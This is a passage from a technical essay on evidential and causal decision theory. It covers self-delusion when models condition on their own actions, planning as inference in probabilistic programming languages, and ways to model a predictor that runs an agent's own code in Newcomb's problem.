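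This explanation does not quite match their calculation. In their model, even agents that meet no kitten take a second action. This idle action has a 50% chance of being "no", which is also the label for not petting. Conditioning on the policy therefore discards half of the infected agents that meet no kitten, although their idle action is unrelated to whether they would pet one. Without the idle action, the probability of infection given the policy is 0.51 and staying away is worth about −5.1, so the policy-evidential agent should see the doctor as well.

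The explanation does hold if the model contains a separate variable for whether the agent would pet a kitten if it met one. Only 20% of the agents that would not pet a kitten have the parasite, so staying away is worth −2. Similarly, in Death in Damascus, EDT's recommendation depended on whether the program observed the merchant's strategy or the city he ended up in. Conditioning on what an agent would do can give a different result from conditioning on what it does, because some of the situations its policy covers never arise.

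Everitt and colleagues judge the theories by how much utility their followers receive. By this standard, CDT does badly in the variants of Newcomb's problem and EDT does badly in the problems with the parasite, so they reject both as final answers. Causal decision theorists would dispute this standard for the same reasons they give against the argument from wealth.

### Mistaking one's own past actions for evidence

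In all three sequential theories, the history h includes the agent's past actions, so even a causal agent treats an action as evidence about the hidden state once it has acted. In the one-step problem, a causal agent would use a probability of 0.5 that it has the parasite while deciding, then raise it to 0.8 after petting a kitten.

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, describe a setting in which this kind of update is a mistake. They consider models that learn to predict sequences of actions and observations from recordings of an expert, and then choose actions themselves by sampling from their own predictions. Their simplest example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens the right box:

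```
prize ← UNIFORM{box 1, box 2}
action ← CASE prize OF
    box 1 ↦ open box 1
    box 2 ↦ open box 2
OBSERVE(action = open box 1)
RETURN(prize)
```

The program returns "box 1" with probability 1. This is correct for someone who watches the expert open box 1. But suppose the model takes the expert's place with no information about where the prize is. It predicts each action with probability 0.5, so it picks a box at random. If it then conditions on its own choice, it assigns probability 1 to the prize being in whichever box it picked. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. If the model treats its choice as an intervention, the probability stays at 0.5.

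The general rule concerns the model's opinion about a hidden variable θ after an action a and an observation o. If the action counts as evidence, the probability of θ is proportional to

P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a),

and if the action counts as an intervention, it is proportional to

P(θ) × P(o | θ, a).

The factor P(a | θ) represents what the expert's choice would reveal about θ. If a model chose the action without access to θ, its update on θ should leave this factor out and use only what happens next.

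Leaving it in can make a failure look like success. Ortega and colleagues also test a model on a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between slot machine arms with unknown payout rates. The best of the five arms pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. The expert picks the best arm with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. Suppose the model starts with a probability of 0.2 that arm 3 is the best, then pulls that arm once.

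| Result of the pull | Action as evidence | Action as intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Pays out | 0.82 | 0.43 |
| Pays nothing | 0.33 | 0.08 |

If the model treats its own actions as evidence, a pull of arm 3 that pays nothing still raises the odds in favour of that arm. The missing payout divides the odds by three, but choosing the arm multiplies them by six. A bad arm pays out about once in four pulls. Four pulls with one payout multiply its odds against any other arm by 144 if the model treats its actions as evidence, and divide them by 9 if it does not.

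Ortega and colleagues show three runs of twenty pulls for each method, where arm 1 is the best. When the model conditioned on its past actions, it settled on arm 3 in one run, mostly chose arm 2 in another, and found arm 1 only in the remaining run. When it treated its past actions as interventions, it tried more arms at first and favoured arm 1 by the end of all three runs. Six runs are only an illustration, but the results match the formulas' predictions.

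The error disappears if the model's observations include the hidden variable. Once the prize's location is given, the action provides no further information about it, so conditioning and intervening on the action give the same result. The tickle defence relied on the same fact, with the smoker's desire as the observed variable. Ortega and colleagues expect the error to be small whenever the observations reveal most of what the expert knew.

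They also propose a way to train the model to avoid the error. The model chooses its own action at each step, and an expert who knows the hidden variable then reveals what they would have done. The training penalises the model for giving the expert's action a low probability. The expert must be able to respond to whatever the model does. Recordings are generally not enough, because once the model departs from the recorded action, the rest of the recording no longer applies, and another recording that begins with the model's action may come from a case where the hidden variable has a different value.

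### What an action is evidence about

An evidential decision theorist can defend EDT against the prize-or-frog example. Suppose the prize is worth 1 and the frog −1. An agent that knows it is choosing blindly should give the prize a probability of 0.5 in whichever box it opens, so EDT values each action at 0, which is the average value of a random choice. Conditioning on either action in the expert's model gives a value of 1 because it uses the expert's probabilities instead of the agent's. An agent that used this value would pay far too much to play.

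This reply also explains why Everitt and colleagues can treat past actions as evidence when Ortega and colleagues warn against it. Everitt and colleagues assume that the hidden state influences what the agent does, as the parasite does. In the prize-or-frog problem, the prize's location influenced the expert's actions but doesn't influence the model's. A past action is evidence about its own causes, so the mistake is to treat the model's actions as if they had the same causes as the expert's.

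Language models may make this mistake because they produce text by predicting the next word, and each word they produce becomes part of the context for later predictions. Ortega and colleagues argue that a model should treat the user's words as observations and its own as interventions. Otherwise, it treats its own output as evidence about facts that were available to the people who wrote its training text but are not available to it.

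Experiments in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that a model's own errors, when left in its context, lead to further errors. The paper calls this effect self-conditioning. On a long task, Gemma3 12B performed better when it could see only its most recent turns, and so fewer of its earlier errors. The context could be shortened only because the task did not require the model to remember anything from far back. Prompting models to check their own work did not fully remove the effect.

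*Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu et al., 2026) tested 11 models on 8 reasoning tasks and found that failed attempts in the context lowered performance by 10–20%. The new answers repeated the structure of the earlier errors. In the models with the strongest effect, repeated self-correction could make the answers steadily worse. The effect persisted even when the models received outside feedback or had successfully verified the attempts themselves. Fine-tuning and cleaning up the context each removed only part of it.

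This resembles the bandit, where a pull that yields no reward still makes the model more confident in the arm. But neither experiment shows that the models are drawing a mistaken inference about a hidden variable. They might just be copying patterns in their context, including errors that someone else made. One could distinguish these explanations by varying how much the context reveals about the hidden variable. If Ortega and colleagues' account is right, the effect should shrink as the context reveals more.

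Researchers on imitation learning, which trains a system to copy an expert's behaviour, have studied the hidden variables more directly. According to *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), earlier methods dealt either with a fixed hidden context that the expert knows and the imitator does not, or with hidden noise that affects the expert's actions but not how the environment changes. The paper combines these cases and extends them to hidden variables that the expert knows only in part, that change over time, and that affect both the actions and the environment. According to *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026), some methods do not require knowing which variables cause which, but instead make stronger assumptions about the probabilities, for example that the hidden influence lasts only a limited time.

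An agent can also have good reason to treat its own actions as evidence. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes Bayesian agents that are uncertain about themselves as part of the world, and so predict their own actions along with everything else. When several such agents run similar algorithms, each can use its predictions about itself to reason about the others, which allows forms of cooperation unavailable to agents that treat themselves as separate from their environment. This similarity is a real common cause of the agents' actions, so an agent that ignored its own action would lose evidence about the others.

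## Planning by inference in WebPPL

The programs in the previous sections apply EDT by observing an action and returning a utility. Researchers in artificial intelligence and cognitive science often represent agents with programs that instead draw an action, observe that the agent reaches its goal, and return the action. This method is called planning as inference. It can be written in a few lines in the probabilistic programming languages Church, which is based on Lisp, and WebPPL, which is based on JavaScript.

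### Inferring the action from success

*Inference about inference*, a chapter of an online textbook that uses Church, gives the example of Sally, who wants a cookie from a vending machine with two buttons. In the notation of the earlier programs, she chooses a button like this:

```
button ← UNIFORM{a, b}
snack ← CASE button OF
    a ↦ 0.9 bagel + 0.1 cookie
    b ↦ 0.1 bagel + 0.9 cookie
OBSERVE(snack = cookie)
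RETURN(button)
```

The program returns 0.05 (a) + 0.45 (b), which normalises to 0.1 for button a and 0.9 for button b. In general, Bayes' rule gives

P(a | success) = P(a) × P(success | a) / P(success),

where P(a) is the action prior and P(success) is the validity. If success has a utility of 1 and failure 0, then P(success | a) is the conditional expected utility V(a). With a uniform prior, the most probable action is therefore the one EDT recommends.

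A lopsided prior can change this. If Sally started out 95% likely to press button a, the program would weight button a at 0.095 and button b at 0.045, so a would be the more probable choice even though it rarely produces a cookie. The loop that implements EDT avoids this problem by dividing by each action's probability separately.

The result also depends on how the agent uses the probabilities. If Sally draws her button from the normalised distribution, she gets a cookie with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, compared with 0.9 if she always presses b.

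Tolpin and Dobkin (2021) criticise this kind of choice in *Bob and Alice Go to a Bar*. Bob and Alice each go to the first of two bars 55% of the time, and Alice wants to meet Bob. Conditioning on a meeting raises her probability of going to the first bar to 0.55² / (0.55² + 0.45²), or about 0.60. But if she knows that Bob prefers the first bar, she should always go there. Tolpin and Dobkin object that the program treats a future event as a present observation, a mistake they relate to Newcomb's paradox. Conditioning keeps only the runs in which Alice is in the same bar as Bob, as if she had known where he was going. Their objection applies to an agent that samples its action from the conditioned distribution, but an agent that takes the most probable action always goes to the first bar.

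### Two ways to weight utility

An OBSERVE statement either keeps a run or discards it, which is too crude when some outcomes are only somewhat better than others. WebPPL therefore has a further statement, `factor(x)`, which multiplies the weight of a run by eˣ. A programmer can use it in two ways. The first calculates the expected utility of the action and gives the action the weight

P(a) × exp(α × V(a)).

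This is softmax choice. The number α determines how strongly the agent favours better actions. At α = 0 the utilities have no effect, and as α grows the agent becomes almost certain to take the best action. The second way applies `factor` to the utility of each individual run, so the total weight of an action is

P(a) × Σ P(o | a) × exp(α × U(o)).

Suppose an agent can have a utility of 1 for certain or an even chance of 1.8 or 0. With a uniform prior and α = 1, the two methods favour different options:

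| | Sure 1 | Even chance of 1.8 or 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 1 | 0.9 |
| Weight from expected utility | e¹ = 2.72 | e⁰·⁹ = 2.46 |
| Resulting probability | 52% | 48% |
| Weight from individual runs | e¹ = 2.72 | 0.5 × e¹·⁸ + 0.5 × e⁰ = 3.52 |
| Resulting probability | 44% | 56% |

The exponential function rises more and more steeply, so a lucky run adds more weight than an unlucky one takes away. Increasing α makes softmax choice more reliable but makes the other method worse. These are the probabilities of choosing the sure 1:

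| α | Weighting by expected utility | Weighting each run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.502 | 0.501 |
| 1 | 0.525 | 0.435 |
| 10 | 0.731 | 0.001 |

The restaurant example in *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018) shows the same reversal. Tom's meal can be bad, good or spectacular, with utilities of −10, 6 and 8. The probabilities of these outcomes are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 at an Italian restaurant and 0.05, 0.9 and 0.05 at a French one, so the expected utilities are 3.2 and 5.3. The textbook's agent uses softmax choice and goes to the French restaurant with probability 0.89. If the program instead weighted each run, Tom would go to the Italian restaurant with probability 0.62, because it serves a spectacular meal more often.

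Weighting each run is still a form of EDT, but for a different utility function. With a uniform prior, the most probable action is the one EDT would recommend to an agent with utility exp(α × U). Making the probability of success a linear function of utility avoids this change. In the example with the sure 1, if each run succeeds with probability U / 1.8, observing success gives the sure option a weight of 0.556 and the gamble 0.5. The agent then chooses the sure option with probability 0.53.

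Softmax agents choose the worse option fairly often. *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs* uses them mainly to infer people's preferences from their choices, and they suit this purpose because people make mistakes too. Tolpin and Dobkin think varied choices need not be mistakes. For example, someone who eats scrambled eggs on 60% of mornings and porridge on the rest might be less happy eating eggs every day.

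### Repairs for the preference for risk

Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, attributes the preference for risk to how conditioning affects chance events. The agent receives a reward at each step, and a variable that marks the step as optimal is true with probability exp(reward). Rewards must be zero or negative so that exp(reward) is a valid probability. The program conditions on every step being optimal. If each action has only one possible result, the most probable sequence of actions is the one with the highest total reward. But if the results are random, conditioning also makes good luck more probable, so the agent plans as though it had some control over its luck. In the example above, the gamble pays off in half of all runs before weighting and in 86% after.

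Levine's repair fixes the probabilities of chance events at their true values and lets only the probabilities of actions vary. It then looks for the distribution of this kind closest to the one weighted by reward. This is a form of variational inference, which approximates a distribution by the best member of a restricted family. For a single choice, it gives the softmax probabilities, so the agent again chooses the sure 1 with probability 0.52. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the same correction and calls the optimism "an artifact of exact inference in the model, not a feature".

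*What type of inference is planning?* (2024) shows that, even without the repair, conditioning produces optimal choices if actions have deterministic results and the reward is all or nothing. In that case, every remaining run contains a sequence of actions that guarantees success. If results depend on chance and the agent has several choices to make, conditioning can favor a worse action. Suppose the agent first chooses between action A, which gives a 0.6 chance of success, and action B, which leads to a second choice between certain success and certain failure. B is better, because the agent can then choose success. But a program that draws the second choice uniformly gives B only a 0.5 chance of success, so A gets the higher probability.

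Tolpin (2026), in *MDP Planning as Policy Inference*, infers a whole policy instead of a sequence of actions and events. The weight of a policy is the exponential of its average total reward, so rewards are averaged over chance before the exponential is taken. This agrees with Levine's repair for a single choice but not when the agent can return to an earlier situation. In Tolpin's example, one action ends the task with a reward of 1. The other earns nothing and has an even chance of returning the agent to the same choice. Tolpin's method gives the rewarding action a probability of 0.73, while the method that Levine's repair leads to gives it 0.55. The latter maximizes randomness in the agent's choices as well as reward, so the chance to choose again raises the probability of the action that earns nothing. Under Tolpin's method, the agent draws an action the first time it reaches a situation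 and repeats it on every later visit.

The preference for risk can return when a computer estimates the average reward from simulations. Tolpin's algorithm compares ten simulated policies at a time and gives them the same random events, so that a policy does not gain weight just because its simulation was lucky. With shared events, an agent in a small grid with a swamp beside the starting square mostly moved away from the swamp. When each policy had its own random events, the agent often moved right, which risked slipping into the swamp.

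Other researchers treat the attitude to risk as something to choose. *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (2026) discusses a planning objective of the form

(1/λ) × log E[exp(λ × total reward)],

where E stands for the average and λ sets the attitude to risk. The gamble above is worth 1.26 at λ = 1 and 0.94 at λ = 0.1, compared with 1 for the sure option. As λ approaches zero, the value approaches the ordinary average of 0.9, and a negative λ makes the agent cautious.

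Active inference, a related approach from neuroscience, scores plans by their expected free energy. According to *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026), one part of this quantity measures how far the predicted outcomes are from a preferred distribution, which one can take to be proportional to exp(reward). For fully observed outcomes like these, minimising this part means maximising the average reward plus the entropy of the outcomes, a measure of how spread out they are. This criterion also favours the gamble, which scores 0.9 + 0.69 = 1.59 against 1 for the sure option. Recording an irrelevant coin toss alongside the sure payment would raise the sure option's score to 1.69 and reverse the ranking. EDT avoids this problem because it is partition invariant.

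### When a planning agent is evidential

Sally's program draws the button independently of everything that happens earlier, so EDT and CDT agree, as they did about the student deciding whether to study. Tom's program passes the name of a restaurant to a function and averages the utilities of the meals that the function returns, without observing his action. Passing the restaurant as an argument has the same effect as an intervention.

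The source file for Tom's chapter contains a comment, not visible on the web page, that reads "address evidential vs causal decision theory?" The chapter does not discuss this, and the choice between the two theories makes no difference for Tom.

It does matter if the model connects the action with something earlier. Suppose the agent in the smoking lesion problem plans by inference, with staying well as her only goal. The earlier program drew the gene first and then an action that depended on it. Observing that she is well leaves

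0.29 (smoke) + 0.41 (abstain),

so abstaining has a probability of 0.59, although smoking is harmless. If the program draws the action independently of the gene, each action has a weight of 0.35 and the agent is indifferent.

The same is true of Newcomb's problem. Di Lavore and Román connect the agent's action with the prediction by adding a line that observes that they are equal. If a planning program includes this line and observes that the opaque box is full, it returns one-boxing with probability 1. Without the line, observing a full box leaves each action with probability 0.5. Planning as inference can therefore implement either theory, depending on the model the programmer chooses.

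### Inference inside inference

In Church and WebPPL, inference is an ordinary function, so one inference can call another. This lets a program represent someone who reasons about another person's reasoning. *Inference about inference* uses this nesting to infer Sally's goal from the button she presses.

Suppose that button b is broken and produces a bagel or a cookie with equal probability, while button a still produces a bagel 90% of the time. Sally presses b. An observer who initially thinks that she is equally likely to want either snack can reason in two steps:

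1. For each goal, run Sally's planning program. If she wants a cookie, she presses b with probability 0.5 / (0.1 + 0.5) = 0.83. If she wants a bagel, she presses b with probability 0.5 / (0.9 + 0.5) = 0.36.
2. Apply Bayes' rule to the two goals. The probability that she wants a cookie is 0.83 / (0.83 + 0.36) = 0.70.

Button b itself favours neither snack, but Sally would probably have pressed a if she had wanted a bagel.

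The inner inference normalises separately for each goal. This was a mistake in the Monty Hall problem, but it is correct here because Sally chooses a button whatever her goal is, and a goal being hard to achieve does not make her less likely to have it. If a single program instead drew a goal, a button and a snack, and conditioned on Sally pressing b and the snack matching her goal, the probability of a cookie would be only 0.50.

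*Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (2026) notes that probabilistic programs can express this kind of nested inference, but Bayesian networks, which represent variables and their dependencies as a graph, cannot. The string diagrams described earlier can express it to a fixed depth if they have a box that normalises its contents. In *Compositional Inference for Bayesian Networks and Causality*, Jacobs, Széles and Stein (2025) use such boxes to model a game in which Alice and Bob want to meet but cannot communicate. Each draws a place from a shared prior, simulates the other's choice, and conditions on the two places being the same.

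Jacobs and colleagues show that each further simulation multiplies by the prior once more. If the first bar has prior probability 0.55 and Bob only draws from the prior, Alice chooses that bar with probability 0.60, based on the square of the prior. A Bob who simulates this Alice chooses it with probability 0.65, based on the cube. The probability reaches 99% at the 23rd power, and in the limit both always go to the more popular bar. Normalising once at the end is enough here because each simulation is the same whatever the outer program has drawn.

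### A predictor that runs the agent's program

The predictor in the earlier programs for Newcomb's problem was a random variable that matched the agent's choice. A language with recursion can also represent a predictor that runs the agent's own decision procedure:

```
agent():
    for each action x:
        V(x) = mean payoff of world(x)
    return the x with the highest V(x)

world(x):
    prediction ← agent()
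    RETURN(payoff(prediction, x))
```

This program never finishes. To calculate V(one), `agent()` runs `world(one)`, which runs `agent()`, which has to calculate V(one) again. *Inference about inference* describes the same problem when a teacher chooses examples by simulating a learner, who interprets them by simulating the teacher.

An agent function can call itself without recursing forever if each call concerns a later decision and there is a last one. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, by Evans, Stuhlmueller and Goodman, describes agents that predict their own future choices this way. Its example shows that an agent can run its own code and still predict wrongly. Suppose an agent divides the value of money by 1 plus the number of days until it arrives. It prefers $80 in eight days to $70 in seven, since 80/9 is greater than 70/8. After seven days it prefers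 the $70, since 70 is greater than 80/2. A "naive" agent simulates its later choice with delays measured from today, so it wrongly predicts that it will wait. A "sophisticated" agent resets the delay to zero in the simulation and predicts correctly.

In Newcomb's problem, however, the predictor simulates the same decision the agent is making, so no later decision ends the calls.

#### A depth limit

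One solution is to give each call a depth that falls by one with each nested call. At depth 0, the agent chooses at random. With prizes of $1 and $10, the agent at depth 1 values one box at $5 and both boxes at $6, so it takes both. At depth 2, the predictor runs the depth-1 agent and predicts two boxes, so one box is worth $0 and both are worth $1. The agent again takes both, as it does at every greater depth.

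From depth 2 onward the prediction is always right, but the agent still gives up the $10 because `world(x)` calculates the same prediction whatever x is. A depth limit treats the simulation as a separate, simpler agent whose choice is already settled, which is how a causal decision theorist sees it.

Adding OBSERVE(prediction = x) to `world(x)` connects the prediction with the action. At depth 1, one-boxing is then worth $10 and two-boxing $1, so the agent takes one box. But at depth 2 the predictor is certain to predict one box, so the observation for two-boxing has zero validity and the value of two-boxing is undefined. A softmax agent avoids this problem because it gives every action a positive probability.

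The depth can also affect the answer. In *Inference about inference*, a teacher shows one side of a three-sided die, and a learner guesses which of two dice it came from. Die B lands on green with probability 0.3 and die A with probability 0.2, so a learner who sees green and does not think about the teacher gives B a probability of 0.6. But B also has a red side that never comes up on A, and a helpful teacher would tend to show red for B. A learner who accounts for this gives B a probability of only about 0.4. The chapter also describes stopping the recursion at random, with a fixed probability at each call. This avoids choosing one depth, but the results depend on the stopping probability.

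#### A fixed point

Storing the result of each call, as programs often do to avoid repeated work, does not stop the regress, because the second call to `agent()` comes before the first has a result to store. In *A Dynamic Programming Algorithm for Inference in Recursive Probabilistic Programs*, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2012) treat the missing probabilities as unknowns. Their algorithm turns the calls into a system of equations and solves it, often by starting with a guess and improving it repeatedly. This works if the equations have a unique solution.

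For the predictor above, let p be the probability that `agent()` returns "one". One-boxing is worth 10p and two-boxing 10p + 1, so the agent always takes both boxes and p is 0. At a fixed point, the predictor and the agent have the same probabilities, but they don't necessarily draw the same action. If `agent()` returned each action half the time, two separate calls would agree only half the time.

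Some problems have no fixed point. In Death in Damascus, if Death simulates the merchant and waits in whichever city the simulation chooses, the merchant's best reply is always the other city. A merchant who chooses by softmax has a fixed point, fleeing with probability of about 0.4995 when α = 1. Skyrms's model of deliberation converged to the same probability under CDT.

The meeting game has more than one solution. Alice and Bob can both be certain to go to the first bar or both be certain to go to the second, and the equations do not determine which. Demski and Garrabrant point out that a predictor that tells an agent its prediction can exploit the existence of multiple solutions. If several predictions would each come true once announced, the predictor can control the agent by choosing which one to announce.

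#### A shared stored result

The third solution represents the result of the decision procedure by a single draw that both the predictor and the agent use. Church has an operation for this, `mem`, which makes a random function return the same value whenever it receives the same arguments.

```
decide = mem(draw from UNIFORM{one, two})
prediction ← decide()
choice ← decide()
OBSERVE(choice = one)
RETURN(payoff(prediction, choice))
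```

With `mem`, the first call to `decide()` draws an action and the second returns the same one, so one-boxing is worth $10 and two-boxing $1. Without `mem`, the two calls would be independent and the values would be $5 and $6. Stuhlmüller and Goodman's algorithm also reuses work between calls, but it reuses their probabilities rather than their results.

The function `decide()` cannot contain the loop that compares the actions, because that would bring back the regress. Instead, the function stands for the loop's result, which the agent does not know until it has finished deliberating. The program therefore assumes the connection between prediction and choice rather than deriving it from the agent's code.

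| Method | What the predictor uses | Effect of supposing one-boxing | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth limit | A separate run of a simpler agent | The prediction stays the same | Two boxes |
| Fixed point | A separate run with the same probabilities | The prediction stays the same | Two boxes |
| Shared stored result | The same result as the agent | The prediction becomes "one" | One box |

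The recommendations in the first two rows apply to `world(x)` as written, without the extra OBSERVE statement. The right method depends on how the agent and the predictor work. If the agent's code is deterministic and the predictor runs an exact copy with the same inputs, their results must be equal, so a single shared result fits best. If the agent's choice depends on a coin the predictor has no access to, their results can differ, and the program should store the agent's policy but flip the coin separately for each. A predictor that uses a rough model of the agent needs a weaker connection, such as a channel that reports the stored result with 80% accuracy.

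When the prediction and the choice share the result of `decide()`, this can also lead to one-boxing without conditioning on the action. If we set that result from outside, both change, so one-boxing is still worth $10 and two-boxing $1. If we set only the variable `choice`, the prediction stays at even odds and two-boxing is better by $1. *Functional Decision Theory* recommends the first kind of intervention, and CDT as usually understood uses the second.

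*Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* (2020) separates the part of an agent that forms beliefs from the part that decides, and lets the first be uncertain about the second. On this analysis, the best choice depends on how much more the predictor knows about the agent's decision system than she does, by her own estimate. If she believes that the predictor knows no more than she does, only two-boxing is optimal. In the program with a stored result, the predictor has the largest possible advantage, because it has the result of the agent's deliberation while she is still uncertain about it.
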